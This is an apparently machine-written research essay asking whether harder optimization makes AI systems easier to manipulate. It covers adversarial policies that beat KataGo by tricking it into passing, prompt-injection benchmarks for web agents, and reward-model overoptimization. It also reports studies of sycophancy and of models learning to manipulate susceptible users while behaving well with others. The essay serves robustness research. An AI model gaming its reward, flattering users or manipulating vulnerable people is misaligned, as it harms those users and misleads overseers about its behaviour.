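# Does optimizing harder against a specification make AI systems easier to manipulate?

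## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

Developers build most modern AI systems by optimization. They pick something they can score, such as games won or the ratings people give to answers, and adjust the system over many rounds until the score is high. A system built this way can be very good at its task and still lose to an opponent with very little skill. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games but lost to amateurs.

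More training might fix a vulnerability like this one, or it might leave it in place. Training may even have helped create it. Anyone deciding how hard to train a system that strangers will be able to attack needs to know which of these is true.

### The vocabulary

A *specification* is whatever developers train or select a system to score well on, such as a game result, a reward function, or a learned model of human ratings. *Optimization pressure* is how far the training or selection pushes toward a high score. *Targeted manipulation* means choosing inputs or moves, through channels the system normally accepts, to make that system (the *victim*) fail in a way the adversary wants. The Go opponent fits this definition because it could only place stones or pass, like any other player, whereas an intruder who rewrote the program's files would not.

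A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or words, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each option. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a number called a reward, and the training algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that earned more reward. KataGo learned Go through *self-play*, which is reinforcement learning against copies of itself. An *adversarial policy*, such as KataGo's odd opponent, learns to beat one fixed opponent and may play badly against any others.

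Developers first train a language model only to predict text, which gives a *base model*. They then tune it to behave like an assistant, partly through *preference tuning*, which trains it toward answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) fit the language model to the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, as *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) explains.

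Tuning moves a model away from where it started, and *KL divergence* measures how far. Draw answers $y$ from the tuned policy $\pi$ and average the log of how much likelier each one has become than it was under the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The result is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

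### How developers turn up the pressure

The plainest way is to train for longer. In RLHF there is often a second dial, because developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as reward minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence, and treat $\beta$ as the pressure. The ideal solution has a simple form:

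$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward. Suppose a model has two answers that are equally likely at the start, and one scores a point higher. At $\beta = 1$ the tuned model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and at $\beta = 3$ it does so 95% of the time. (Many papers use $\beta$ for the weight of the KL penalty, so a large $\beta$ means low pressure.) *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training lists recent recipes for tool-using agents that have no KL penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. One can still measure how far such a model has drifted, but no term in the objective penalizes that drift.

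Pressure can also come after training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest, so a larger N applies more pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes the resulting KL divergence as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 0.6 nats for four samples and 5.9 for a thousand. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the same expression as an upper bound. Game programs search by examining positions before each move. The number of positions examined is the program's *visits*, and more visits push the same network harder toward a winning move.

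These measures of optimization pressure do not share a scale. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence from the initial model than best-of-N does for a comparable change in score, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. KL can still be used to order the stages of one training run, but not to determine whether a model trained by reinforcement learning is under more pressure than one whose output is chosen as the best of a thousand samples.

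### Two claims and their opposite

The *weak claim* is that more optimization does not by itself remove exploitable weaknesses. The *strong claim* is that more optimization, other things being equal, makes a system more exploitable. People easily confuse the two, partly because the same striking failures illustrate both.

A third view, opposed to both, is that optimization makes a system harder to manipulate. A better player makes fewer mistakes, so an adversary has fewer to exploit. Self-play seems especially promising because the system trains against a copy of itself that can exploit its errors. Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, though real training runs stop well short of that ideal.

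All three positions appear in a single essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, several of whose researchers also worked on the Go attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues mainly for the weak claim, that capability does not guarantee robustness. It also concedes that capability often helps, citing image classifiers that resist attack better after pre-training. It raises the possibility that the most capable systems of any period are especially vulnerable, because accuracy and robustness seem to trade off against each other. These positions can all be true, since training could fix many small vulnerabilities while making a large one worse.

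A successful attack on one highly trained system supports only the weak claim. KataGo was trained extensively and an adversary still beat it, so the training had not removed the weakness. But the attack doesn't show whether the training caused the weakness. A KataGo with a tenth of the training might have had the same blind spot and many others, and nobody can tell without attacking that version too.

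The difference shows up in the mathematics as well. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) proves, under an assumption about the class of policies, that an objective which scores a policy under only one fixed condition cannot tell a fragile policy from a robust one. Both reach the maximum, so training gives no signal about fragility in either direction. That is the weak claim in formal dress. The strong claim needs an actual push the wrong way, and *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines something close to it, a "self-undermining property":

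$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}} < 0$$

In words, if the policy's parameters $\theta$ change slightly in the direction that raises the training score fastest, the score in deployment falls. In the proof, this happens because other actors adapt to the policy, and the proof works only if they react strongly enough. So the property is possible, but we need experiments to find out how often real systems have it.

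### What a fair test looks like

The experiment has to test one system at several levels of optimization pressure. Comparing a strong model with a different, weaker one is easier and far more common, but the two will also differ in size, data and training method, and these differences matter a lot. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports a public competition to hijack 13 models, found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training method than on its raw capability. Comparing successive checkpoints (saved copies) of one training run, or running one model with different values of N, avoids most of this problem.

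At each level the researcher then needs a *refitted attack*, one trained or tuned afresh against that version, because reusing an attack fitted to another version can mislead. In Go, Wang and colleagues found that an attack fitted to the final KataGo network also worked on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. An attack fitted to that early checkpoint worked poorly on the later versions. Testing every version with only the late attack would make it look as if training created the weakness, while using only the early attack would make it look as if training cured it. Both conclusions would come from the mismatch between the attack and the version being tested.

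The attacker also needs *a fixed budget*, the same at every level. Without one, an attacker in a game could train for longer than the victim and become the better player, which is why Wang and colleagues tracked how much computing their adversary used (under 14% of KataGo's own). For language models, the budget may be a number of attempts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines its attacks separately for each defence, with up to ten rounds of queries and nothing carried over between defences. But a budget can be too small, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues for assuming an attacker with ample computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence and not the limits of the tester. Running the test at more than one budget would help with this.

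Finally, researchers have to report results both with and without attack. *RAISED* (2026), which studies agents that read text planted by an adversary, separates three measures: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that achieve the adversary's goal. The third measure alone can make a bad system look secure. *WASP* (Evtimov et al., 2025) found that attacks on web agents partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but that the agents often could not finish the attacker's task, which the paper calls "security by incompetence". If a more heavily trained agent can finish that task, its attack success rate rises even though it is no easier to divert.

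### How far it falls and where it lands

Suppose agent A wins 50% of its games against ordinary opponents and 30% against an adversary. Agent B wins 99% and 3%, respectively. Agent C is a variation on B that does better against the adversary.

| Agent | Wins without attack | Wins under attack | Points lost | Share of wins lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20 | 40% |
| B | 99% | 3% | 96 | 97% |
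| C | 99% | 40% | 59 | 60% |

B does worse than A by every measure, but the result for C depends on the measure. C loses almost three times as many points as A, and a larger share of its wins, so it looks fragile if we judge by how much its performance drops. It still wins more games than A under attack, so it looks sturdier than A if we judge by how well it performs there.

Part of the problem is that a weak system's score has less room to fall. A's score can drop by at most 50 points, and that of an agent that wins 2% of its games can drop by at most two. If an attack brings every agent to zero, each agent's drop equals its starting score, so the better agent always appears more fragile. Dividing the drop by the starting score removes this limit, but the two measures can still disagree, as C shows.

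The strong claim should be judged by the level of performance under attack. The standard measure in game theory is *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent gains above the value of the game under perfect play. In an even game without draws, that value is a 50% chance of winning. If the attacks in the table were the best possible, A's exploitability would be 20 points, B's 47 and C's 10. A real attack gives only a lower bound, since a better one may exist. If A and B were early and late versions of one system, each facing an attack refitted to it on the same budget, the result would support the strong claim. If the late version were C instead, the result would count against the claim, however large the drop. The drop would still matter to someone who chose the system for its 99% and planned around it.

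Real agents show the same split. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated robots trained in the ordinary way with robots trained against an adversary that distorts what they sense. On a running task called HalfCheetah, the ordinary robot's average total reward fell from 5,048 undisturbed to 3,281 under one of the attacks, a drop of 35%. The adversarially trained robot's reward fell only 4%, from 1,412 to 1,359, but was still less than half the ordinary robot's. Under the most damaging attack the order reversed, with the ordinary robot falling to −213 and the other earning 1,079. Anyone who compared reward levels under the weaker attack alone would have wrongly picked the ordinary robot as the more robust. The study compares two training methods, so it does not test the strong claim, but it does show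 that the result depends heavily on the choice of measure and the strength of the attack.

### Two neighbouring problems

Systems often game their own reward, and this can look like vulnerability to manipulation. Gao and colleagues trained language models against a reward model, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. As optimization pressure increased, the larger model's score rose and then fell, while the score used for training kept rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across several tuning methods. The pressure does harm here, but there is no outside adversary, so the finding is about the quality of the answers, not how well the model resists attack. The FAR.AI essay recasts the reward model as the victim and the model in training as its attacker. In that framing, more pressure strengthens the attacker without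 making the victim any weaker.

AI systems can also manipulate people, which is the subject of *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026, Google DeepMind). *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses "targeted manipulation" to mean models manipulating users, the reverse of what manipulation means here. Its models were trained on simulated users' approval. They learned to pick out the users whose approval they could win by harmful means and to behave well with the rest, so they were gaming their reward and manipulating people at once.

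Sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, is both a way of earning reward and a vulnerability to manipulation. The model learns the habit because people who like agreement reward it, and any later user can then exploit it.

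## Why might a more optimized system be more fragile?

Sycophancy is easy to explain because ratings reward it. KataGo's weakness is harder to explain, because nothing in its training rewarded losing to such a weak player. Researchers in control engineering, physics and machine learning have described four mechanisms that could explain weaknesses like this. Some show how optimization could create a weakness, while others show only why it would leave one in place. A counterargument from game theory is that optimizing for the right thing removes every weakness an opponent could use.

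### Training corrects only the errors it meets

Training fixes a mistake only if the system makes it often enough to affect the score. Suppose a game program misplays a certain kind of position and always loses from it. Early in training, it reaches such a position once in every 100 games, so fixing the mistake would add a percentage point to its win rate. As it improves, its games vary less, and it reaches such a position only once in a million games. Fixing the mistake would now add 0.0001 percentage points, too little to detect amid the noise in its results. But an adversary who can steer the game into such a position will still win every time.

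More generally, an error in situation $s$ lowers the training score by about

$$d_\pi(s) \times c(s)$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ reaches $s$ during training and $c(s)$ is the cost of the error there. Under attack the adversary chooses the situation, so $d_\pi(s)$ no longer protects the system and it pays the full cost.

So far this supports only the weak claim. The strong claim requires the early policy to have handled the situation better than the late one does. That could happen because a neural network uses the same parameters for every position. Adjustments that improve its play in common positions also change its play in positions it no longer meets, and training doesn't correct the resulting errors there. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a similar failure in curve fitting. A simple curve can match the data well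 over the observed range and be badly wrong outside it, and selecting for extreme values moves a system outside that range.

This explanation assumes that a policy trains mostly on situations it reaches by itself, and that an adversary can force it into others. If so, successful attacks should lead the policy into situations that were rare in training, and training on those situations should remove the errors. An attack that works in situations the policy often encountered in training would be evidence against the explanation. If further optimization itself makes the policy more fragile, early checkpoints should also do better than late ones in some of the situations the policy has stopped reaching.

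### Optimization spends the safety margin

Engineers usually build a bridge to carry more than the expected load. If the specification doesn't reward that spare strength, optimization will tend to sacrifice it to improve whatever is measured.

The clearest proof that optimization can make a system more fragile comes from control engineering. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is a method for designing controllers for systems with linear dynamics and random disturbances. It minimizes a combined measure of deviations from the target and the effort of correcting them. If the controller can measure the system's full state, the optimal design has a guaranteed safety margin, so it stays stable even if the system responds to the controls half as strongly as the engineer's model assumed. But in LQG the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and *Guaranteed margins for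 LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that there is then no guaranteed margin. Some optimal controllers become unstable when the system differs only slightly from the model.

Doyle's proof is a single example with two state variables. Let $m$ be the system's true response to the controls divided by the response the model assumed, so that $m = 1$ means the model is right. The system can be stable only if

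$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)\,df > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + (1-m)\,df > 0$$

where $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$. Here $q$ is the weight on accuracy relative to effort, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the disturbances the designer expects. The second condition means that $m$ must stay below $1 + 1/(df)$. When $q$ and $\sigma$ are close to zero, $d$ and $f$ are both about 4, so the system tolerates a response up to 6.25% stronger than expected. When both are 10,000, it tolerates about 0.01%.

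Each of these controllers is optimal for its own specification, so optimality does not guarantee any particular margin. Raising $q$ alone also shrinks the margin toward zero. Like $\beta$ in preference tuning, $q$ sets how much performance counts relative to a penalty. Doyle notes that engineers had often made these same changes hoping to improve a design's sensitivity.

The example does not show that every LQG controller is fragile. In the same system, a designer can restore almost the whole margin by assuming instead that very large disturbances enter through the same channel as the controls. Doyle advised designers to test the margins of each design and to consider making the state estimator deliberately less than optimal.

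Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* applies a similar idea to complex systems in general. Its model is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it, and the yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. If a forester plants at random, the yield rises with density up to a critical point and then collapses, because fire can then cross the whole forest. If the forester instead adds trees one at a time, each where it raises the expected yield most, the yield climbs above 90%, and the trees form compact patches separated by firebreaks.

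The firebreaks cluster where sparks are likely. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves a continuous version of the model and finds that in two dimensions the best patch size is proportional to $p^{-2/3}$, where $p$ is the local chance of a spark. Where sparks are a thousand times rarer, the best patches are a hundred times larger. These large patches add little to the average loss when lightning starts the fires, but an arsonist would target the largest one. The design is also sensitive to flaws, since one tree planted in a firebreak lets the fire through.

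A random forest with as many trees would be close to one connected patch, and the arsonist could destroy nearly all of it, so planning did not make the forest easier to burn. A better comparison is between the forest tuned to lightning and a planned forest with the same total length of firebreak but equal patches. The tuned forest loses less to lightning and more to arson, and the strong claim depends on this difference. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model does not represent any specific system realistically.

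Optimization also creates fragility in finance and logistics. Banks often measure risk by *value-at-risk*, the loss a portfolio should exceed only, say, 5% of the time. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) proves that optimizing this measure produces positions whose outcomes jump at the threshold, so a small error in the model can have a large effect. In *De-risking solutions to optimization problems* (2026), an optimized shipping plan concentrates traffic on a few activities, so an adversary can do disproportionate damage by disrupting them.

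The mechanism works only if raising the score reduces spare strength. If it does, systems should become less able to absorb unplanned disturbances as their scores approach the maximum, and giving up a little of the score should restore a lot of robustness. Checkpoints that kept getting better at handling disturbances they weren't trained for would be evidence against the mechanism.

### Predictive features can be fragile

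A classifier, such as a program that labels photographs, learns to use any feature of its input that helps it predict the label. An adversary can easily alter some of those features. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a small mathematical model to show how relying on them can make a classifier more accurate but less robust.

The task is to guess a label that is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the rest of the time. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 cuts the noise's standard deviation to 0.01 and leaves the mean 0.03 from zero. That is three standard deviations, so the sign of the average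 matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

If an adversary shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label, the average of the weak features moves from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and it then predicts the label correctly only about 0.1% of the time. The shift is tiny compared with the noise in any single feature. It is also far too small to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that relied on the strong feature alone would keep its 95% accuracy.

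Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier can escape. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, and a classifier makes errors at a rate of at most $\delta$ without attack, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ this comes to $19\delta$:

| Accuracy without attack | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
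| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier has to override the strong feature when that feature is wrong, and it can recognize those cases only because the weak features indicate the opposite class. By shifting the weak features, the adversary can make an ordinary case look exactly like one of these exceptions.

This is the clearest version of the strong claim, because each point of accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum possible accuracy under attack by 19 points. The result depends on three assumptions: the strong feature is imperfect, the fragile features contain information that the strong one lacks, and the adversary can shift all the fragile features at once. If a training run fits the model, accuracy under a refitted attack should rise at first and then fall as the system learns fragile features. Tsipras and colleagues also expect attacks to transfer between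 separately trained systems, since all of them would rely on the same fragile features. If accuracy rose both with and without an attack until the end of training, this mechanism could not be the main one.

### Does real data force this trade-off?

Early measurements suggested that more optimized systems are more fragile. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that smaller changes to the image could fool the more accurate ones. On the paper's fitted curve, the change needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is only about a third as large as the change needed to fool one with 60% accuracy. Results from later, larger models suggest the opposite. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models and found that attacks succeeded less often against models trained on more data,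 and considerably less often against larger models.

These two studies tested different kinds of disturbance, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 2018 study computed its attacks from each model. Zimmerli and colleagues used random noise, masks, altered objects and changes of style, which do not adapt to a model's weaknesses. Both studies compare different models, so neither isolates the effect of optimization pressure.

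The main objection to the trade-off is that real images may not resemble the toy model. In that model the two classes overlap, since random noise can give an example of either class almost any weak features. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some colour value, while a typical attack changes each value by at most 0.031. An attack of that size cannot move an image even halfway to another class. A classifier that assigned each image to the nearest class would therefore be both accurate and robust, and Yang and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists whenever classes are this far apart. They attribute the trade-off to current training methods. When they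 added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, two methods of robust training produced classifiers that were more accurate both with and without attack.

Training may not find such a classifier even though one exists, and two results from 2026 suggest what finding it might take. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) studies the average distance from an example to the point where the classifier changes its answer. Under assumptions about the data that include some unavoidable error, it proves that this distance must be small if a classifier fits its training examples perfectly and has only about as many parameters as examples. To fit the data and keep the distance large, the classifier needs roughly one parameter for every number in the dataset. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each,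 that is about 150 million parameters, though fewer are needed if the images really vary in fewer dimensions. In the paper's experiments, the distance grew as networks became wider, which suggests that some of the trade-off arises because models are too small.

The other obstacle is the amount of data needed. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) allow classifiers of any complexity. They prove that if the adversary can move an input by $\varepsilon$, the boundary of the most robust classifier lies within a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the most accurate one's boundary, or within a constant times $\varepsilon$ if that boundary is smooth. But the number of examples their finite-data guarantee requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. With ten dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a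 middle value of their exponent gives $10^{20}$ examples.

Morris and colleagues describe the toy result as applying to linear classifiers, but Tsipras and colleagues prove it for every classifier, even with unlimited data. The results are compatible because two boundaries can be close together and still have many examples between them. In the toy model, a shift of just 0.03 in each weak feature moves the average example to the boundary.

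The trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack persists even in training designed to prevent it. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) removed the hardest examples from adversarial training, in which the system trains on attacked inputs. Accuracy under attack rose and ordinary accuracy fell, perhaps because a network that memorizes hard examples also picks up fragile features. The trade-off is not fundamental for images, because the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, although *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still lists it among the fundamental limits. The question is more open for language, because a small change of wording can change the right answer, which makes it much harder to say how far apart two classes of text are.

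### An adversary can exploit the flaws in a proxy

Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they optimize a *proxy*, something measurable that usually correlates with it. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that correlation tends to break down once people optimize for the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player.

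Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways for a proxy to fail. In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise that raises the score. In the *extremal* variant, optimization reaches unusual conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. In the *causal* variant, acting on the proxy does nothing for the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. In the *adversarial* variant, someone else who knows the proxy arranges for its optimization to serve their own ends.

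Suppose a shop ranks 1,010 products by their reviews, and ten of them come from a fraudster who has bought enough fake reviews to put them above all the rest. If the shop stocks the top 500 products, 2% of its range is fraudulent, but if it stocks only the top ten, its whole range is. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal model, the adversary likewise ties the error in the proxy to their own goal in advance, so the other side's selection advances that goal. Here more optimization helps the adversary, provided that the adversary can influence the errors in the proxy.

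*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to an earlier version of the scheme, argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The objection has some merit because Manheim and Garrabrant's adversary works by causing the other three failures. The category is still useful here because it predicts who benefits from the failure. Gao and colleagues did not expect their curves for reward-model overoptimization to capture the adversarial variant, because the models they studied in 2022 were not powerful enough to adopt adversarial strategies.

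Optimizing a proxy too hard may do harm or merely stop helping. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that which of these happens depends on how common very large errors in the proxy are. If they are common enough, further optimization can make the true outcome worse. An adversary who can plant large errors makes them more common.

A proxy can also omit something entirely. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that people value and limited resources to divide among them. The system's objective includes only some of these attributes. They prove that if the optimization converges, it leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could raise its score by trading a little of it for more of an attribute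 in the objective.

One of their examples is a recommendation feed whose value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement first brings all four to 5, which raises the total to 20. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement rise to 7.1 each, but the total falls to 14.1. In other cases, the loss can be unlimited if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for them.

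Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no outside adversary. It applies to manipulation if the proxy omits resistance to attack and that resistance competes with the score, as it does when raters prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact condition for that case. If resistance instead improves with skill, as when a better chess player falls for fewer traps, the theorem gives no reason to expect optimization to reduce it. The proxy mechanism therefore predicts harm specifically where the score rewards behaviour an adversary wants. If harder optimization weakened a system equally everywhere, including where the proxy is accurate, some other mechanism would have to be responsible.

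### Optimizing against the worst opponent

The opposing theory begins with *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is a convenient example. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Suppose that developers train a policy to score well against an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Paper earns 0.1 per game on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.1. Start from a policy that plays all three equally, and apply pressure $\beta$ with the same exponential formula as in preference tuning:

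| Pressure $\beta$ | Average score against the training opponent | Average loss to the best opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The policy moves toward playing only paper, and an opponent who plays only scissors beats it almost every time. Harder optimization has gained the policy 0.1 per game but made it more exploitable, which matches the strong claim.

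Now change the specification and leave the rest alone. Instead of the score against one opponent, let the developers maximize the score against whichever opponent is worst for the policy. Write $u(\pi,\mu)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\mu$, and $v$ for the value of the game under perfect play. Then

$$J(\pi) = \min_{\mu} u(\pi,\mu), \qquad \text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - J(\pi)$$

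Every gain in $J$ now reduces exploitability by the same amount. The policy with the highest possible $J$ is the *minimax* policy, which no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays each option a third of the time, so it gives up the 0.1 per game that it could have won from the biased opponent.

The same reversal occurs in the models that predict fragility. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in a version of their toy problem with slightly stronger weak features, a standard linear classifier trained for ordinary accuracy scores above 99% without attack and below 1% under attack. The same kind of classifier scores 95% with or without attack when it is trained on worst-case inputs. In the forest model, a forester who planned for an arsonist would make all the patches the same size, because the arsonist always burns the largest. Newman and colleagues optimized just as hard as before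 but made a milder change to the objective, counting large losses more heavily than small ones. On a 128-by-128 grid, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to between 0.888 and 0.900, and fires that destroy the entire forest disappeared.

In theory, more optimization protects a system if the specification includes the adversary. Otherwise, the effect depends on whether resistance to manipulation happens to improve with the score, as it sometimes does. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network of two neurons that learns to separate two points. Ordinary training, with no adversary in the objective, eventually places the boundary as far as possible from both points, which is the most robust position. But the remaining distance to that position shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of training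 steps. Halving the distance that remains after a thousand steps takes about a million steps in total, so extra training would be a very slow way to make such a system robust.

The minimax guarantee also requires training to find the strongest opponent against every policy it considers, which is impossible in a game as large as Go. Self-play instead uses a current copy of the system, which shares its blind spots, and adversarial training uses whatever attacks the developers can generate. Preference tuning has no opponent unless developers add one, and the people who rate the answers are usually not trying to make the model fail.

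## How do weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

Self-play should remove exploitable weaknesses in Go if it does so anywhere, because the game is zero-sum and a program can play itself millions of times. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they found, although enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019.

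In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A stone's *liberties* are the empty points directly next to it, and connected stones of one colour form a group that shares its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### How KataGo learns and searches

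KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy output gives each move a probability, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. Playing straight from the policy output, the network is about as strong as a weak professional. It becomes much stronger with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations before each move. At each of KataGo's turns in a continuation, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

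$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions already examined after $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for $c$, $N(c)$ is the number of those positions, and $N$ is the total for all moves. The constant $\alpha$ sets how widely the search explores. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the search has examined 90 positions after move A and 10 after move B. A has an average value of 0.60 and a probability of 0.7, so it scores 0.68. B has an average value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3, so it scores 0.77. The search therefore tries B next, even though A has the higher average value. On the opponent's turns, the search follows the moves that look worst for KataGo. Once the search has used up its visits, KataGo tends to play the move it examined most.

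In self-play, KataGo chooses the moves for both sides this way. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy output to match the search results and the value output to predict who won. The improved network makes the next searches better, and the cycle repeats. The main network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games. They estimate that training took at least 15,881 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor), and that the network is superhuman from about 128 visits per move and much stronger than any human at 4,096.

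### Training an opponent for one victim

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and read the outputs, but it had no access to the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

The adversary began as a small network with random parameters and no knowledge of Go. It played repeatedly against a version of KataGo whose parameters stayed fixed, and it learned only from its own turns because the goal was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

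The main change was to the adversary's search. In ordinary self-play, a program can predict its opponent's moves with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's network would predict KataGo's moves incorrectly, so whenever the adversary's search reached one of KataGo's turns, it queried KataGo's network and drew a move from the policy output. This let the adversary plan to exploit mistakes that KataGo was likely to make, including mistakes that no good player would make. The method treats KataGo as if it did not search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

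An untrained adversary that played only against KataGo at full strength would lose every game and learn little, so the researchers used a curriculum that began with an early KataGo checkpoint. Each time the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later checkpoint. For the stronger of their two attacks, the researchers then let KataGo's final network search, starting at two visits per move and ending at 131,072.

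### Winning by passing

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It trained for 20.4 GPU-days, using 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It secures one corner and scatters a few stones through the large areas that KataGo surrounds. KataGo could capture these stones, and two human players would agree to remove them. But under the computer rules used for these games, stones stay on the board until someone captures them, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. KataGo passes with the stones still there, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game. Most of KataGo's area then doesn't count, so the adversary's corner gives it the higher score.

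Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and its training had included the rules used in these games. This counts against some observers' suspicion that it was only following human etiquette. Its estimates of who was winning were also badly wrong. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% after its last move, yet it won only three. On average, it predicted a win by 135 points when it was one move from losing by 86.

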